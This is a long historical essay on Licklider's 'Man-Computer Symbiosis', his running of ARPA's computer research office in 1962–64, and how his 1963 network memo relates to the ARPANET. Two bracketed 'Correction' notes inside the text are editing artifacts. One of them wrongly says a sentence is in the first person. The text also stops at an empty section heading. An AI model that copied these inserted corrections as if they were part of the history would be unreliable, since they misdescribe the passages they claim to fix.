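# J.C.R. Licklider's man-computer symbiosis and the early agenda of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office

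## What did Licklider propose in "Man-Computer Symbiosis"?

Man-computer symbiosis is a close, interactive partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together. The American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider made the case for it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), an eight-page article in an engineering journal. Two and a half years later he took charge of computer research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

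Most people who used computers in the 1950s used batch processing. They handed in a program on cards or tape, operators ran the submitted programs one after another, and results came back hours or days later. On MIT's IBM 704 the average wait was over a day, according to *Extending Interactivity*, a history of early time-sharing. One large exception was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the US air defence system that joined radar, computers and human operators, for which MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory. SAGE operators sat at screens and labelled aircraft with a light gun, at 23 linked sites according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Time-sharing was a way to give ordinary users the same immediacy, by switching the computer among several people so quickly that each could work as if they had it to themselves.

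Licklider came to computers from the study of hearing. In the early 1950s he was the only psychologist among about 20 physicists on the air defence study that led to Lincoln Laboratory, as he told Aspray and Norberg (1988) in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. Wesley Clark, who designed the laboratory's TX-2 computer, urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at its console. In 1957 he moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consultancy that agreed to buy him a digital computer. The first, an LGP-30, took two and a half days to solve a model that his analogue machine solved 30 times a second. The second, the prototype of the PDP-1, arrived in 1959. He and his colleagues kept it running day and night and built a small time-sharing system that gave each of four people a quarter of the screen.

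Much of the 1960 argument appears in two earlier documents. In "The Truly SAGE System", a 1957 manuscript for the Air Force, Licklider sketched a network of information centres, each with a large computer that many people would use at once. According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, the manuscript contains one of the earliest written uses of "time-sharing" in that sense. The phrase "man-computer symbiosis" seems to appear first in a report he gave to an Air Force study in November 1958, and the 1960 article took the idea out of its military setting.

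### Neither extended man nor automatic machine

Licklider borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larvae live and feed inside the fig's ovary. Neither species can survive without the other. He used "symbiosis" to mean a close union of two dissimilar organisms, and in 1960 he found no such union between humans and computers.

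Older machines did not meet Licklider's definition of symbiosis because they contained only one organism, the human operator. The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the equipment extended the operator's arm or eye. Licklider used the engineer J.D. North's phrase "mechanically extended man" for these systems. Newer computer-centred control systems did not meet the definition either, because in them people extended the machine. The designers had tried to automate everything and left people the tasks that proved infeasible to automate. Licklider called these systems "semi-automatic" and suggested that they could fairly be called "humanly extended machines".

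He did not name SAGE in that passage, but the adjective he used begins its full name, Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and he had made the same complaint about SAGE explicitly in the 1958 report. He objected to the roles it gave its operators. Most of them were there to help the machine through a fixed procedure, and few were using it to think. SAGE did have screens, pointing devices and real-time responses, which are most of what people now associate with interactive computing, and later in the article Licklider even credits its computers with suggesting courses of action.

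Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks then thought to belong to it. His evidence included Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. He conceded the distant future to machines, partly, he wrote, to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", counting himself among them. He proposed symbiosis for the years before machines reached that point.

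### Two aims

A computer of 1960 could follow different branches depending on intermediate results, but the programmer had to foresee every branch. If something unforeseen came up, the run stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider granted that this requirement sometimes helps by forcing the user to think clearly, and that anyone who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need symbiosis. He was interested in the remaining problems. Some are very hard to think through in advance, and people could solve them faster by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning. There are others that nobody can even formulate without a computer's help. His first aim was to bring the computer into this formulative thinking, the work of finding out what the problem is and which hypotheses to test.

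The second aim was to use computers in decisions that cannot wait. Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle by batch processing. A commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The commander would then receive a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to explore by simulation, long after the battle had ended.

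In the example, the machine works for less than six minutes out of more than a week, so a processor a hundred times faster would not help the commander. The commander needs access to the machine while still thinking about the problem, and a way to ask it a half-formed question.

### The 85 per cent

Licklider's proposal assumes that a computer would speed up thinking if people could get access to one. To support this assumption, he looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work. He found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how he spent his own working hours. He concluded that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech in noise. No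 two of the experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data and then a few seconds finding the answer.

This is thin evidence. Licklider was the only subject, and he also observed himself, classified the activities and argued for the conclusion. He published no log, and he dropped the detailed plan when he found that keeping records was becoming his main occupation. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (Fano 1998), a memoir by an MIT colleague, calls the exercise "detailed and lengthy", but Licklider headed it "preliminary and informal" and said he knew the sampling was inadequate. Preparing and thinking are also harder to separate than the percentage suggests. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he often knew how a result would come out before he had quite finished the plotting. That could mean the rest of the plotting was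 wasted effort, or that some of the thinking happens during the drudgery.

Licklider did not convert the figure into a speed-up, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose a computer does the preparatory 85 per cent *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job that took one unit of time now takes 0.15 + 0.85/*k*, so the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*k*).

At *k* = 2 that is 1.7, and at *k* = 10 it is about 4.3. If the other 15 per cent is unchanged, the factor never exceeds 1/0.15, or about 6.7, however fast the machine is. These gains are large, but they depend heavily on one uncertain number, the 85 per cent of time spent on preparation. If preparation took half the time, the ceiling would be 2. The gains also assume that instructing the computer takes no time. If it took a tenth of the original time, the gain at *k* = 10 would drop from 4.3 to about 3.

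The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, but Licklider reported that clerical feasibility had decided what he attempted "to an embarrassingly great extent". A ratio of times leaves out any study that he would never have started by hand. This argument does not seem to depend on the 85 per cent figure at all, and it is probably the better one for his case.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "That argument does not depend on the 85 per cent at all, and it is probably the better one for his case."]

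A much larger time study from the same years, *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information* (Halbert and Ackoff, 1959), gives a different picture. Trained observers checked what about 1,500 chemists were doing at two random moments a day for nine days. In the industrial groups, the chemists were thinking or planning alone in 6.0 per cent of the observations, which fits Licklider's sense that little of the day goes on thought. But they were treating data in only 6.4 per cent, so a computer that did all of that work instantly would have sped up their day by about 7 per cent. Scientific communication took 33.4 per cent, and a machine could have shortened the reading and searching in it, though the category also covers conversation. The comparison is loose, because the observers sampled the whole working day and Licklider counted only what he regarded as thinking.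 Still, it suggests that a psychologist with a lot of data to plot had more to gain from a computer than these chemists did.

### Who does what

Licklider based the division of labour on differences between people and computers. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that do many things in parallel and can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers are fast and accurate, but they perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and are constrained by their programs. He admitted that a rigorous comparison would need many qualifiers.

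People would set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would form hypotheses, think up mechanisms and models, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would remember roughly when someone did relevant work, say around 1947, and which journal might have published it. They would also handle very improbable situations. Each is unlikely, but there are so many that the chance of meeting one is often too large to neglect.

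The computer would answer questions, run simulations, transform data and plot it in whatever way the person asked, or in several ways if the person was unsure. When there was enough data, it would use statistics or game theory to make a first evaluation of a proposed action. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a secondary role.

Licklider justified this list of tasks for the computer by calling them "clerical", but the word does not fit all of them. Unlike plotting a graph, converting a hypothesis into a testable model is often not routine, and he did not explain how a machine would do it. He also expected human and computer contributions to blend so thoroughly in many operations that nobody could neatly separate them.

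### Five prerequisites

The equipment for all this did not exist, and Licklider went through what was missing under five heads.

The first problem was a mismatch in speed. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought, so it would have to divide its time among many users. Licklider expected that in 10 or 15 years there would be a "thinking center", a shared computer that would combine the functions of a library with interactive help in thinking. He pictured a network of these centers, connected to each other by wide-band lines and to individual users by leased wires. The users would split the cost of the huge memories and elaborate programs.

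Licklider next considered memory hardware. Storing any appreciable part of a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. He therefore proposed that the computer hold only the quantitative parts and the references. Books would remain in use, since he thought them already beautifully engineered. Much of the memory could be permanent, either written once or supplied ready-made for reading only, which would make it cheaper and more compact.

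The third problem was how to organize memory so that a person could find things by name or by pattern without searching everything. Licklider's example was the "trie", invented by his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin. To look up "man", the computer starts at a standard register and goes to the cell for *m*, which contains the address of a second register. The cell for *a* in that register gives the address of a third. The computer continues this way until it reaches an end marker, where it finds directions to the stored information. "Manual" uses the same first three steps, so the two words share that storage. A user who looks for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James". The scheme wastes space in a small memory but becomes efficient as the memory grows.

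Licklider suspected that language, the fourth problem he discussed, might be the most serious obstacle. Instructions to a computer specify each step in order, while instructions to a person usually specify a goal and some way to tell when the job is done. For example, people leave Boston for Los Angeles without writing out every turn of the route. He saw two ways to let people instruct computers by goals. One was to write programs that devise their own procedures, where results so far amounted to "demonstration in principle". The other was to build a stock of routines that the user could call by name and string together on the spot, like words in a sentence. He thought the second approach was simpler and likely to arrive sooner, but that it had been neglected because no existing computer could make good use of such a language.

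Licklider discussed input and output last, and this area seemed to him the least advanced. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he knew of none that approached the convenience of pencil and paper. He wanted a desk surface on which both person and computer could write and draw, so that an engineer could sketch a rough table and have the computer straighten it. Teams would need large wall displays. Military commanders might need to communicate with the computer by speech, since they could hardly leave their work to learn to type.

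The first and last of these requirements conflicted. According to *Extending Interactivity*, Clark, who had introduced Licklider to the TX-2, opposed time-sharing at MIT, arguing that it meant giving up video displays and real-time interaction. He proposed a small computer for each person instead, which his colleagues thought unaffordable. "Man-Computer Symbiosis" calls for both a shared machine and a rich display, but does not discuss whether one computer could provide both.

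### The forecasts

Licklider based his timeline on an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before artificial intelligence allowed machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. He reckoned this left "say, five years" to develop man-computer symbiosis and 15 years to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind.

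That range is too wide to be much of a prediction of how long the interim would last. Licklider's firmer claim is that useful partnership would come well before machines could manage alone, and soon enough to be worth building. The case for investment depends on the gap between the two. If symbiosis had taken 20 years to develop and the study group had been right about 1980, there would have been no time left to use it.

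Licklider estimated that truly symbiotic conversation with a computer would need a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, half basic English and half technical terms. Specialists agreed that nobody could build one in 1960, but he knew of several organizations that would happily take it on as a five-year project, provided that people spoke clearly, as if dictating, and without unusual accents. The best result so far was 98 per cent accuracy on the ten spoken digits, so they would be aiming for a vocabulary 200 times larger by about 1965.

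ARPA began a five-year speech programme only in 1971, at $3 million a year. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the agency's computer office, wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1960, Licklider had hoped to see twice that vocabulary within five years.

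The programme roughly met its target. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that in September 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, handled 1,011 words and misunderstood 5 per cent of what people said to it, when the target allowed 10 per cent. It accepted connected speech, which is harder to recognize than separate words. But it worked only on a document-retrieval task with a constrained grammar, it used sound templates fitted to each speaker, and systems of this kind usually took longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. Reddy, who helped to build Harpy, called the programme a rare five-year prediction in artificial intelligence that came true on time. Some ARPA managers disagreed because nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and the agency did not fund the planned second phase. By 1988, Dragon Systems, a company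 founded by two researchers from the Carnegie Mellon effort, had demonstrated an 8,000-word recognizer on a personal computer, for users who paused between words.

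## How did Licklider turn the idea into a research programme at IPTO?

The Pentagon assigned command and control research to ARPA in June 1961, sixteen months before Licklider arrived. Command and control is the military work of gathering information, making decisions and directing forces, and the Kennedy administration wanted better systems for it. ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, for a study, which appeared in November 1961 as *Computers in Command and Control*. The study group's ultimate goal was an automated system, but it thought that people commonly overrated what computers could yet do and that a commander's staff would still have to do most of the information processing. It recommended research on programming techniques, languages for communication between machines and their users, processes such as pattern perception and problem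 solving, and more reliable hardware. Some of this overlaps with Licklider's 1960 list of prerequisites, though the study never mentions time-sharing, which he had put first.

ARPA also had a more mundane problem. The Air Force had decided that it no longer needed the AN/FSQ-32, a large computer built as a back-up for SAGE. Its main software contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica, was losing some of its Air Force work. ARPA took on both the computer and the contractor. Its first command and control budget, $5.8 million in fiscal year 1962, paid for moving the computer to SDC and for research there, including war-game scenarios.

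Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, wanted somebody to run this contract, start others and look after a small behavioural science programme. He approached Licklider and Fred Frick, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory, but neither wanted to leave his job. Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, gave them a sales pitch, and Licklider responded with his own. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had argued that the problems of command and control were essentially problems of man-computer interaction, and had repeated his 1960 article's point about batch processing in battle. Fubini and Ruina agreed. Licklider and Frick tossed a coin for the job, and Licklider took it. According to Fano, he accepted on the understanding that he could do the research mainly in universities, without tying it to any particular military application.

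This is Licklider's account from 26 years later, but Ruina's recollections fit it. Ruina had been asking the intelligence agencies what they could do with their large computers, and had found most of the answers absurd. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of Licklider's work, gives an example of the problem from the computer scientist Les Earnest. At Strategic Air Command headquarters, the general in charge wanted to make sure officers used a multi-million-dollar computer system, so he ordered each watch officer to submit at least two queries per shift, and several months later the logs showed exactly two per shift.

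### Ten laboratories

Licklider took office on 1 October 1962 with a budget of $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office*. He recalled a budget of about $14 million, with $7 million to $9 million already committed to SDC. The official figures for fiscal 1963, the year he arrived, are lower than he remembered, at $9 million for computing and $2 million for behavioural science. SDC's share started at about $6 million. The computing budget rose to $13 million in fiscal 1964 and $14 million in fiscal 1965, which began in July 1964, near the end of his term. He probably confused this later budget with the one he started with.

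[Correction: the last sentence above should not be in the first person and should read: "He probably remembered his last budget as his first."]

The sum was small for ARPA but, as Fano notes, huge compared with what other agencies had for computing. Licklider thought it could support about ten laboratories. He estimated that a laboratory needed at least $300,000 a year to do anything, since it had to have a computer and people to run it, and he wanted at least one to get well over $1 million. Ten laboratories at the minimum would cost $3 million a year. But he also wanted to commit three years' money at the start so that the work would continue after he left, which raised the minimum to $9 million, the whole computing budget for 1963.

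Licklider wanted several laboratories close together because of what he had seen in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He thought that a single group with a surprising result might not be believed, but that neighbouring groups doing related work reinforced each other. He hoped to create similar clusters around Los Angeles and San Francisco.

Licklider looked for research to fund by visiting laboratories rather than sending out calls for proposals, and he sought good people as much as good projects. Somebody warned him that a government employee could only respond to suggestions and could not write other people's proposals, so he used the four surplus SAGE computers as a reason to contact researchers. He asked them whether they wanted one and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations led to proposals. Even so, he told Aspray and Norberg that he practically wrote some of the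 proposals himself, when a researcher he wanted to fund could not see why the Pentagon needed milestones.

Licklider could run the programme with a secretary and, after some months, one colonel because ARPA did not write its own contracts. It issued orders, which other military offices, such as the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, turned into contracts. Those offices also followed up on progress reports. Licklider already had friends in both, and they were glad to join in because they wanted to do more than they could afford. He believed that one project went from concept to contract in two weeks. The colonel, a war hero named Cleven, dealt with the many people who came to sell things, of whom perhaps one in 30 or 40 had something worth funding.

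The method depended heavily on Licklider's personal contacts and judgement. When Aspray pointed out that established computing centres such as Wayne State and Georgia Tech had received no funding, Licklider replied that most centres took in decks of cards and gave back printouts, and held little promise for the research he wanted. However, he refused to fund his old employer, BBN, to avoid a conflict of interest.

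SDC was the contractor Licklider had not chosen. He admired its work on large databases and a translucent desk on which the computer recognized proofreader's marks, but he hated to see its SAGE machine used for batch processing. He hired his former BBN colleague Edward Fredkin's small firm to bring the Cambridge ideas to Santa Monica, and backed an SDC programmer, Jules Schwartz, who turned the machine into a time-sharing system. Licklider admitted that this was "cheating a little bit", since SDC's staff had every right to their own vision. By the time he left, SDC's funding had fallen to about a third of its original level.

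### Project MAC

The first new contract went to MIT, which Licklider visited in mid-October 1962. His enthusiasm spread to Robert Fano, an electrical engineer who by his own account had neither the desire nor the qualifications to manage a large research programme. They reached a tentative agreement in early November, and Licklider had a formal proposal by mid-January 1963. This became Project MAC, which Fano directed. The initials stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multiple-access computer".

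Licklider wanted this proposal to be "statesmanly" because many people in the Pentagon would read it. It had to cover interactive computing and time-sharing, and to treat computers as tools for communication as much as for calculation. He also wanted a good deal of help, such as visits by MIT staff to SDC, but preferred to leave that out of the proposal.

Fano's team at MIT called their effort a project because it would draw on existing laboratories. Licklider let MIT choose which groups took part, but he expected them to include artificial intelligence and graphics. He would have been very unhappy to lose the work on modelling protein molecules, because he needed dramatic examples to show people. The project's funding grew to about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of his computing budget.

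Project MAC opened with a two-month summer study for researchers from the major computer laboratories. Participants could use two large time-sharing systems, one from MIT's Computation Center and the other from SDC. Fano explains that they wrote a few memoranda but no report because they had no significant new conclusion to present. He calls the study a great "get acquainted party" and thinks Licklider intended it as one. Licklider, however, remembered asking for a study that would shape the field and make its direction clear. By that standard the study fell short, though the acquaintances made there may have been more useful to him than a report.

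### The contracts and the 1960 list

By April 1963 the programme funded seven organizations besides SDC and MIT: Stanford University, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the Carnegie Institute of Technology, the University of California at Berkeley and at Los Angeles, and two companies, Information International and Thompson Ramo Wooldridge. These names come from the distribution list of a memo that Licklider sent to his researchers that month, which does not show how much each organization received. Eight of the nine had work related to time-sharing, and four received money for artificial intelligence.

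The contracts follow the prerequisites of the 1960 paper fairly closely. SDC, MIT and Berkeley built time-sharing systems, which addressed the mismatch in speed between people and machines. SDC's database research dealt with memory organization. For input and output, SRI worked on displays and controls, and MIT had an electronic drawing tablet. RAND, a research institute in California, had a different tablet design. Licklider thought it better to have two projects than to choose one, because people tend to "goof up" on such things.

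Artificial intelligence was relevant to the language problem because it was one way to let people instruct computers by goals. IPTO funded AI work by Allen Newell's group at Carnegie, John McCarthy's at Stanford, Marvin Minsky's at MIT and a group at SDC. All four organizations were also working on time-sharing. Few other agencies would have paid for the AI work. The Office of Naval Research did fund AI, but Licklider recalled that most of the others feared they could not defend it. In a paper published in 1964, he argued that AI researchers were working on problems relevant to command and control, but he did not predict an automated command system.

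Memory hardware is harder to find among the contracts he described, perhaps because he expected industry to supply it. He and his BBN colleagues had estimated that the cost-effectiveness of computer hardware doubled every two years, a 16-fold increase in eight years. He concluded that researchers aiming at a practical application eight years away should work on a machine 16 times better than its eventual users could afford at the time. This reasoning supports buying expensive computers for laboratories and waiting for memory prices to fall.

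### Time-sharing or graphics

Time-sharing was an odd priority for an office concerned with command and control, because commanders needed good displays and early time-sharing systems could not support intensive graphics. Wesley Clark had raised this objection at MIT. It carried weight because he understood the technique, having designed the TX-2 so that many input and output devices could take turns using its processor. His group used this design to give one person a rich display, and Ivan Sutherland used the TX-2 to develop Sketchpad, a light-pen drawing program that Licklider greatly admired.

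Licklider's priority on time-sharing directly affected Douglas Engelbart, who studied how computers could help people work at SRI in northern California. Engelbart had proposed a local computer and an interactive workstation. Licklider funded him by early 1963, but asked him to connect a display to SDC's computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, and to experiment under a time-sharing system that SDC had yet to finish. Engelbart later called the first year "very unproductive", but he attributed this to various reasons common in pioneering work, so it is not clean evidence against time-sharing itself. The arrangement does show that Licklider put the shared machine ahead of the better display when he had to choose.

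Licklider's public justification was that a large, fast computer was affordable if many people used it at once. That argument was weakest for the military. In 1962, he and his BBN colleague Welden Clark had written that cost mattered less in critical systems such as SAGE, and that it was no longer wholly uneconomic for one person to think with a medium-sized computer.

A better explanation for Licklider's support of time-sharing is that he wanted the shared thinking centers of his 1960 paper. A small computer for each person would have allowed interaction but not provided the common library. His book *Libraries of the Future* (1965) supports this reading, since it uses the time-sharing systems at MIT, Carnegie and SDC to explain parts of an imagined library network. Still, he never made thinking centers the office's official aim, and he later gave Aspray and Norberg a simpler explanation.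 Researchers needed time-sharing systems before they could study man-computer interaction, he said, and the facilities for much graphics work did not exist. Time-sharing and graphics also conflicted only partly, since Berkeley's time-sharing system had some graphics before he left office.

Unlike Clark, who thought that time-sharing gave each user too little of a computer, several other leading computer people thought that interactive use gave each user too much. They called online use a waste of machines and the whole programme a waste of public money, some of them very loudly. Fano replies that they missed Licklider's main point, that industry could produce more computers on demand but nobody could produce more creative, competent people. Fano ran the largest of the new projects and is hardly neutral. But his reply depends on the price of computers relative to skilled people, and hardware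 prices were falling fast enough to weaken the critics' case every year.

### How much of the agenda was his

Licklider claimed less credit for himself than his admirers give him. He had planned to stay one year and stayed two, which he considered too short to start and finish anything significant. "I had to buy into things," he said, and make them demonstrable so that people had something to look at. The Office of Naval Research had already started Fernando Corbató on time-sharing at MIT. Berkeley had a laboratory and a computer, SDC had a hundred or more programmers, and Engelbart was working with little money. Licklider said there was nothing he could point to and say "I did that", but he did take credit for finding bright people and helping them become a community.

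In *Transforming Computer Technology*, Norberg and O'Neill (2000) describe the office's purpose as improving military command and control systems. The office was created to meet military needs, and the military supplied its first computer and funded all its work. These needs sometimes determined the choice of project too. When the White House wanted work on teleconferencing, Licklider's programme set up experiments with teletype machines.

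Military needs mostly do not seem to have determined which research Licklider funded. He felt little pressure to justify projects on military grounds. He usually argued that soldiers, businessmen and scientists needed the same things, though he knew this was true only in general terms. In speech recognition, for instance, a scientist wants a machine that follows continuous speech, while an intelligence officer may want one that picks out a few critical words. He thought he would have had to be specific if he had stayed longer. He told everyone at the Pentagon that his mission was interactive computing, until they started saying so too. ARPA had called the programme Command and Control Research, but by early 1964 its name was Information Processing Techniques.

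Ruina let this happen partly because the sums were small. Licklider guessed that $10 million or $15 million for computing seemed like no big deal to a director spending $50 million or $100 million on nuclear warhead research, and he called Ruina's supervision "benign neglect". Newell, who received some of the money, thought that Licklider had set out to create the field of computer science, and that in the 1960s it was enough to say that good things for the country and the military would come out of it.

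### After 1964

Licklider chose Sutherland as his successor and later thought this might have been the best thing he did. Sutherland was 26 and a second lieutenant, and ARPA had to make special arrangements so that a colonel would not report to him.

Fano writes that Licklider's successors did not materially depart from his policies. That is plausible for how the office worked, since it continued to back people it trusted and to treat scattered laboratories as one community, but the subject of the research changed. Sutherland made computer graphics a focus and funded new hardware, including a modular computer project under Clark at Washington University and the ILLIAC IV parallel computer at the University of Illinois. Hardware and communication with users were both on the 1961 study's list, so in this respect Sutherland was closer to the office's original brief than Licklider had been. Meanwhile,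 the large time-sharing systems that Licklider had funded were proving complicated and unwieldy, and by 1965 most computer manufacturers had announced their own systems.

Licklider returned as director in January 1974, when ARPA could find no other suitable candidate, and had a much harder time. The Vietnam War had squeezed budgets, and the agency now wanted detailed justification for research. ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, would not accept a proposal without milestones, so Stanford had to restructure one that Licklider thought excellent. Licklider had written milestones into proposals himself in the 1960s, but then they had been a formality. George Heilmeier, who replaced Lukasik in January 1975, pressed Licklider to show that AI research was relevant to defence.

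That April, Licklider warned his researchers in an email that ARPA's leaders were coming to "devalue basic research" in favour of solving the Pentagon's immediate problems, as Telepolis reports. He returned to MIT in the autumn. Years later he took some of the blame, wishing he had been more patient in explaining AI to Heilmeier, a physicist who wanted to understand it as he understood liquid crystal displays.

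## What did the 1963 "Intergalactic Computer Network" memo ask for, and did it lead to the ARPANET?

Many people trace the internet to a memo that Licklider dictated in his seventh month at ARPA. Licklider's *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting* (1963), dated 23 April, was immediately meant to postpone a meeting in Palo Alto. He proposed moving it from 3 May to 10 May because his office had just received an urgent task. The rest of the memo rambles for several pages about what the researchers might discuss. An interruption made him lose his train of thought, and he stopped because he had to catch a plane.

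Licklider addressed the memo to "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network", meaning the people he funded and their colleagues. In the second paragraph, he admitted that he was at a loss to name what they were all doing. He told Pelkey in June 1988 that the phrase was "intentionally grandiloquent", because nobody expected to have a real network soon (*Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider*, Pelkey, 2016).

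Licklider's request was fairly modest. Each researcher needed more software and hardware than he could create alone, so Licklider wanted everyone's plans on one blackboard before they were final. The group could then see who depended on whom and where shared conventions would save work. For instance, he saw little point in every centre inventing its own symbol for "type the contents of". He did not want rigid rules, and he did not ask anyone to build a network.

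### A borrowed plotting program

To work out what a network would need, Licklider imagined himself at a console at SDC with a display, a light pen and a typewriter. He has percentages from a listening experiment at various signal-to-noise ratios and wants to fit a curve to them. He has routines for fitting several kinds of curve but no good program for plotting on a grid. He asks his local computer for one, then the other centres, and a suitable program turns up on a disc in Berkeley. It is written in FORTRAN and his own programs are in JOVIAL, so he wants to bring it over in machine code and call it from them.

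Straight lines and polynomials fit his data badly, but the cumulative normal curve fits tolerably. He searches the network for a program that fits a similar but lopsided curve and finds none, so he writes a program that fits normal curves to subsets of the data, letting the mean and variance change only slowly from one subset to the next. He files the result for others to use and wants a warning if its name breaks the network's naming rules. Much of this is the kind of work that took up his time in 1957, but he can now borrow part of it.

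The example raises problems that Licklider mostly left open. Each centre would have its own language and habits, so the centres needed an agreed way to ask "What language do you speak?" He compared this to the science-fiction problem of starting a conversation between unrelated intelligent beings. The language for controlling the network might be the same as the one for controlling a time-sharing system, which all the centres would then have to share. It might instead be a separate common language, or there might be none, and users would connect their own computers to whatever part of the network they liked. Either the sending or the receiving centre could translate a request, unless everybody agreed on common formats.

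He was also unsure where the computation should run. In the example he supposed it ran at SDC, but he would rather not have to know. In principle the network should determine whether to send the data to the program or the program to the data, though he was willing to choose himself for a while. He did not explain how a program from Berkeley would run on SDC's SAGE machine, although machine code for one type of computer does not normally run on another. Sharing files was also difficult, because nobody should use a file while somebody else is changing it, and some files might need protection like that of classified documents.

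Several of Licklider's worries concerned single computers. He feared that protecting one user's memory from another's would be expensive, and that time-sharing would not work well unless machines could move programs quickly between main memory and slower storage. The network he "nebulously" envisaged had at least four large computers and perhaps six or eight small ones. He thought most or all of them might work together only rarely, but considered the capability worth developing anyway.

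Licklider had meant to review ARPA's military interest in this work but ran out of time. He did say that the military greatly needed solutions to most of the problems researchers would face in using their new facilities well. He hoped that if researchers saw enough advantage in cooperating, they would solve these problems for their own reasons and produce the technology the military needed. ARPA could deal separately with any problem that arose only in military use. This reasoning was convenient for an office that funded universities, but he gave no worked military example comparable to the one about hearing data.

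It is not clear what came of the meeting. In March 2026, Fidelman was still asking an internet history mailing list whether the meeting had taken place and whether any of its members had been there (Fidelman, 2026, *May 10, 1963*).

### From talk to a network

Licklider did little to connect the computers. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had deliberately talked about the intergalactic network without trying to build it, because getting the machines to run was hard enough. He told Pelkey the same thing and added that, with six or eight time-sharing systems planned, the idea of tying them together was "inescapable". If so, someone else would probably have thought of it without him.

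The office did back an early attempt to link three computer centres at the University of California, Los Angeles, with SDC's machine nearby. Accounts differ on whether Licklider or his successor, Ivan Sutherland, was behind it. The attempt failed because the centres' directors did not trust one another and would not give up control of their computers. ARPA did not fund those centres, so it had little leverage. In the memo, Licklider had counted on researchers seeing an advantage in cooperation, but these directors did not see enough of one.

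The best evidence for Licklider's influence comes from Lawrence Roberts, a graphics researcher at Lincoln Laboratory who later ran the ARPANET project. In November 1964, four months after Licklider left ARPA for IBM, both men attended a conference at Hot Springs, Virginia. Roberts recalls in History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network* that he had no strong direction at the time, and that Licklider was arguing for his network. Roberts thought he already knew how to handle the computers themselves, and after talking with Licklider and several others, he concluded that he should work on communication between them.

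Licklider could not fully confirm this when Pelkey asked him. He remembered his own talk and a train journey with colleagues, but he also linked that journey to Robert Fano's 1962 decision to organize Project MAC. He was probably confusing two conferences. Roberts's account deserves more weight because he had less reason to be confused about a change in his own career and was crediting someone else.

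In 1965 Roberts and Tom Marill, who had been in Licklider's group at BBN, used ARPA money from Sutherland to connect Lincoln's TX-2 to SDC's computer across the country. A program on one machine could call a program on the other, much as the memo had described. But the link was too slow to be useful, because it used ordinary telephone calls, which took seconds to set up and carried only a couple of hundred bits per second.

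Robert Taylor, another psychologist, became director of the office in 1966 and started the project that produced the ARPANET. Under Taylor, Licklider said, the idea "ceased to be funny". Every new research site wanted an expensive computer, and Taylor wanted a network that would let sites share the ones ARPA had already bought. He also wanted to connect the communities that had grown up around the separate time-sharing systems. Roberts at first refused to run the project, despite the talks at Hot Springs. He preferred his graphics work and, by some accounts, doubted that Taylor was qualified to direct it. He gave in late in 1966, after Taylor pressured his laboratory, which depended on ARPA for much of its funding.

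The ARPANET's design owed little to Licklider. His memo dealt with languages, programs and files, not with how data would travel between centres. Wesley Clark, the old opponent of time-sharing, proposed putting a small computer at each site to handle the messages so that the large machines would not have to. Licklider remembered Clark winning everyone over at a small meeting in the Pentagon. Licklider had also read many of Paul Baran's RAND studies of distributed communication networks, but he believed that the ARPA group did not learn of them until 1967 or 1968, so he evidently had not passed them on.

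The ARPANET had no central computer, and it linked different kinds of machines so that researchers could use each other's resources. Licklider's 1960 network of thinking centers was more centralized. The network in his 1963 memo was closer to the ARPANET, since its centers were equals with their own languages and a user at one could borrow from another. It was also similar in size, with 10 to 12 computers compared with the 14 that ARPA was planning to connect by 1968.

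The memo was most perceptive about conventions. The first four sites were connected by the end of 1969, but according to Pelkey the software that let their main computers communicate remained a problem until the end of 1971. Few sites would commit enough effort to agree on how it should work. Licklider faced this problem himself as director of Project MAC from 1968 to 1970. He told his staff to expect the network to take at least 10 per cent of their effort, and they didn't like it.

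### The 1968 paper

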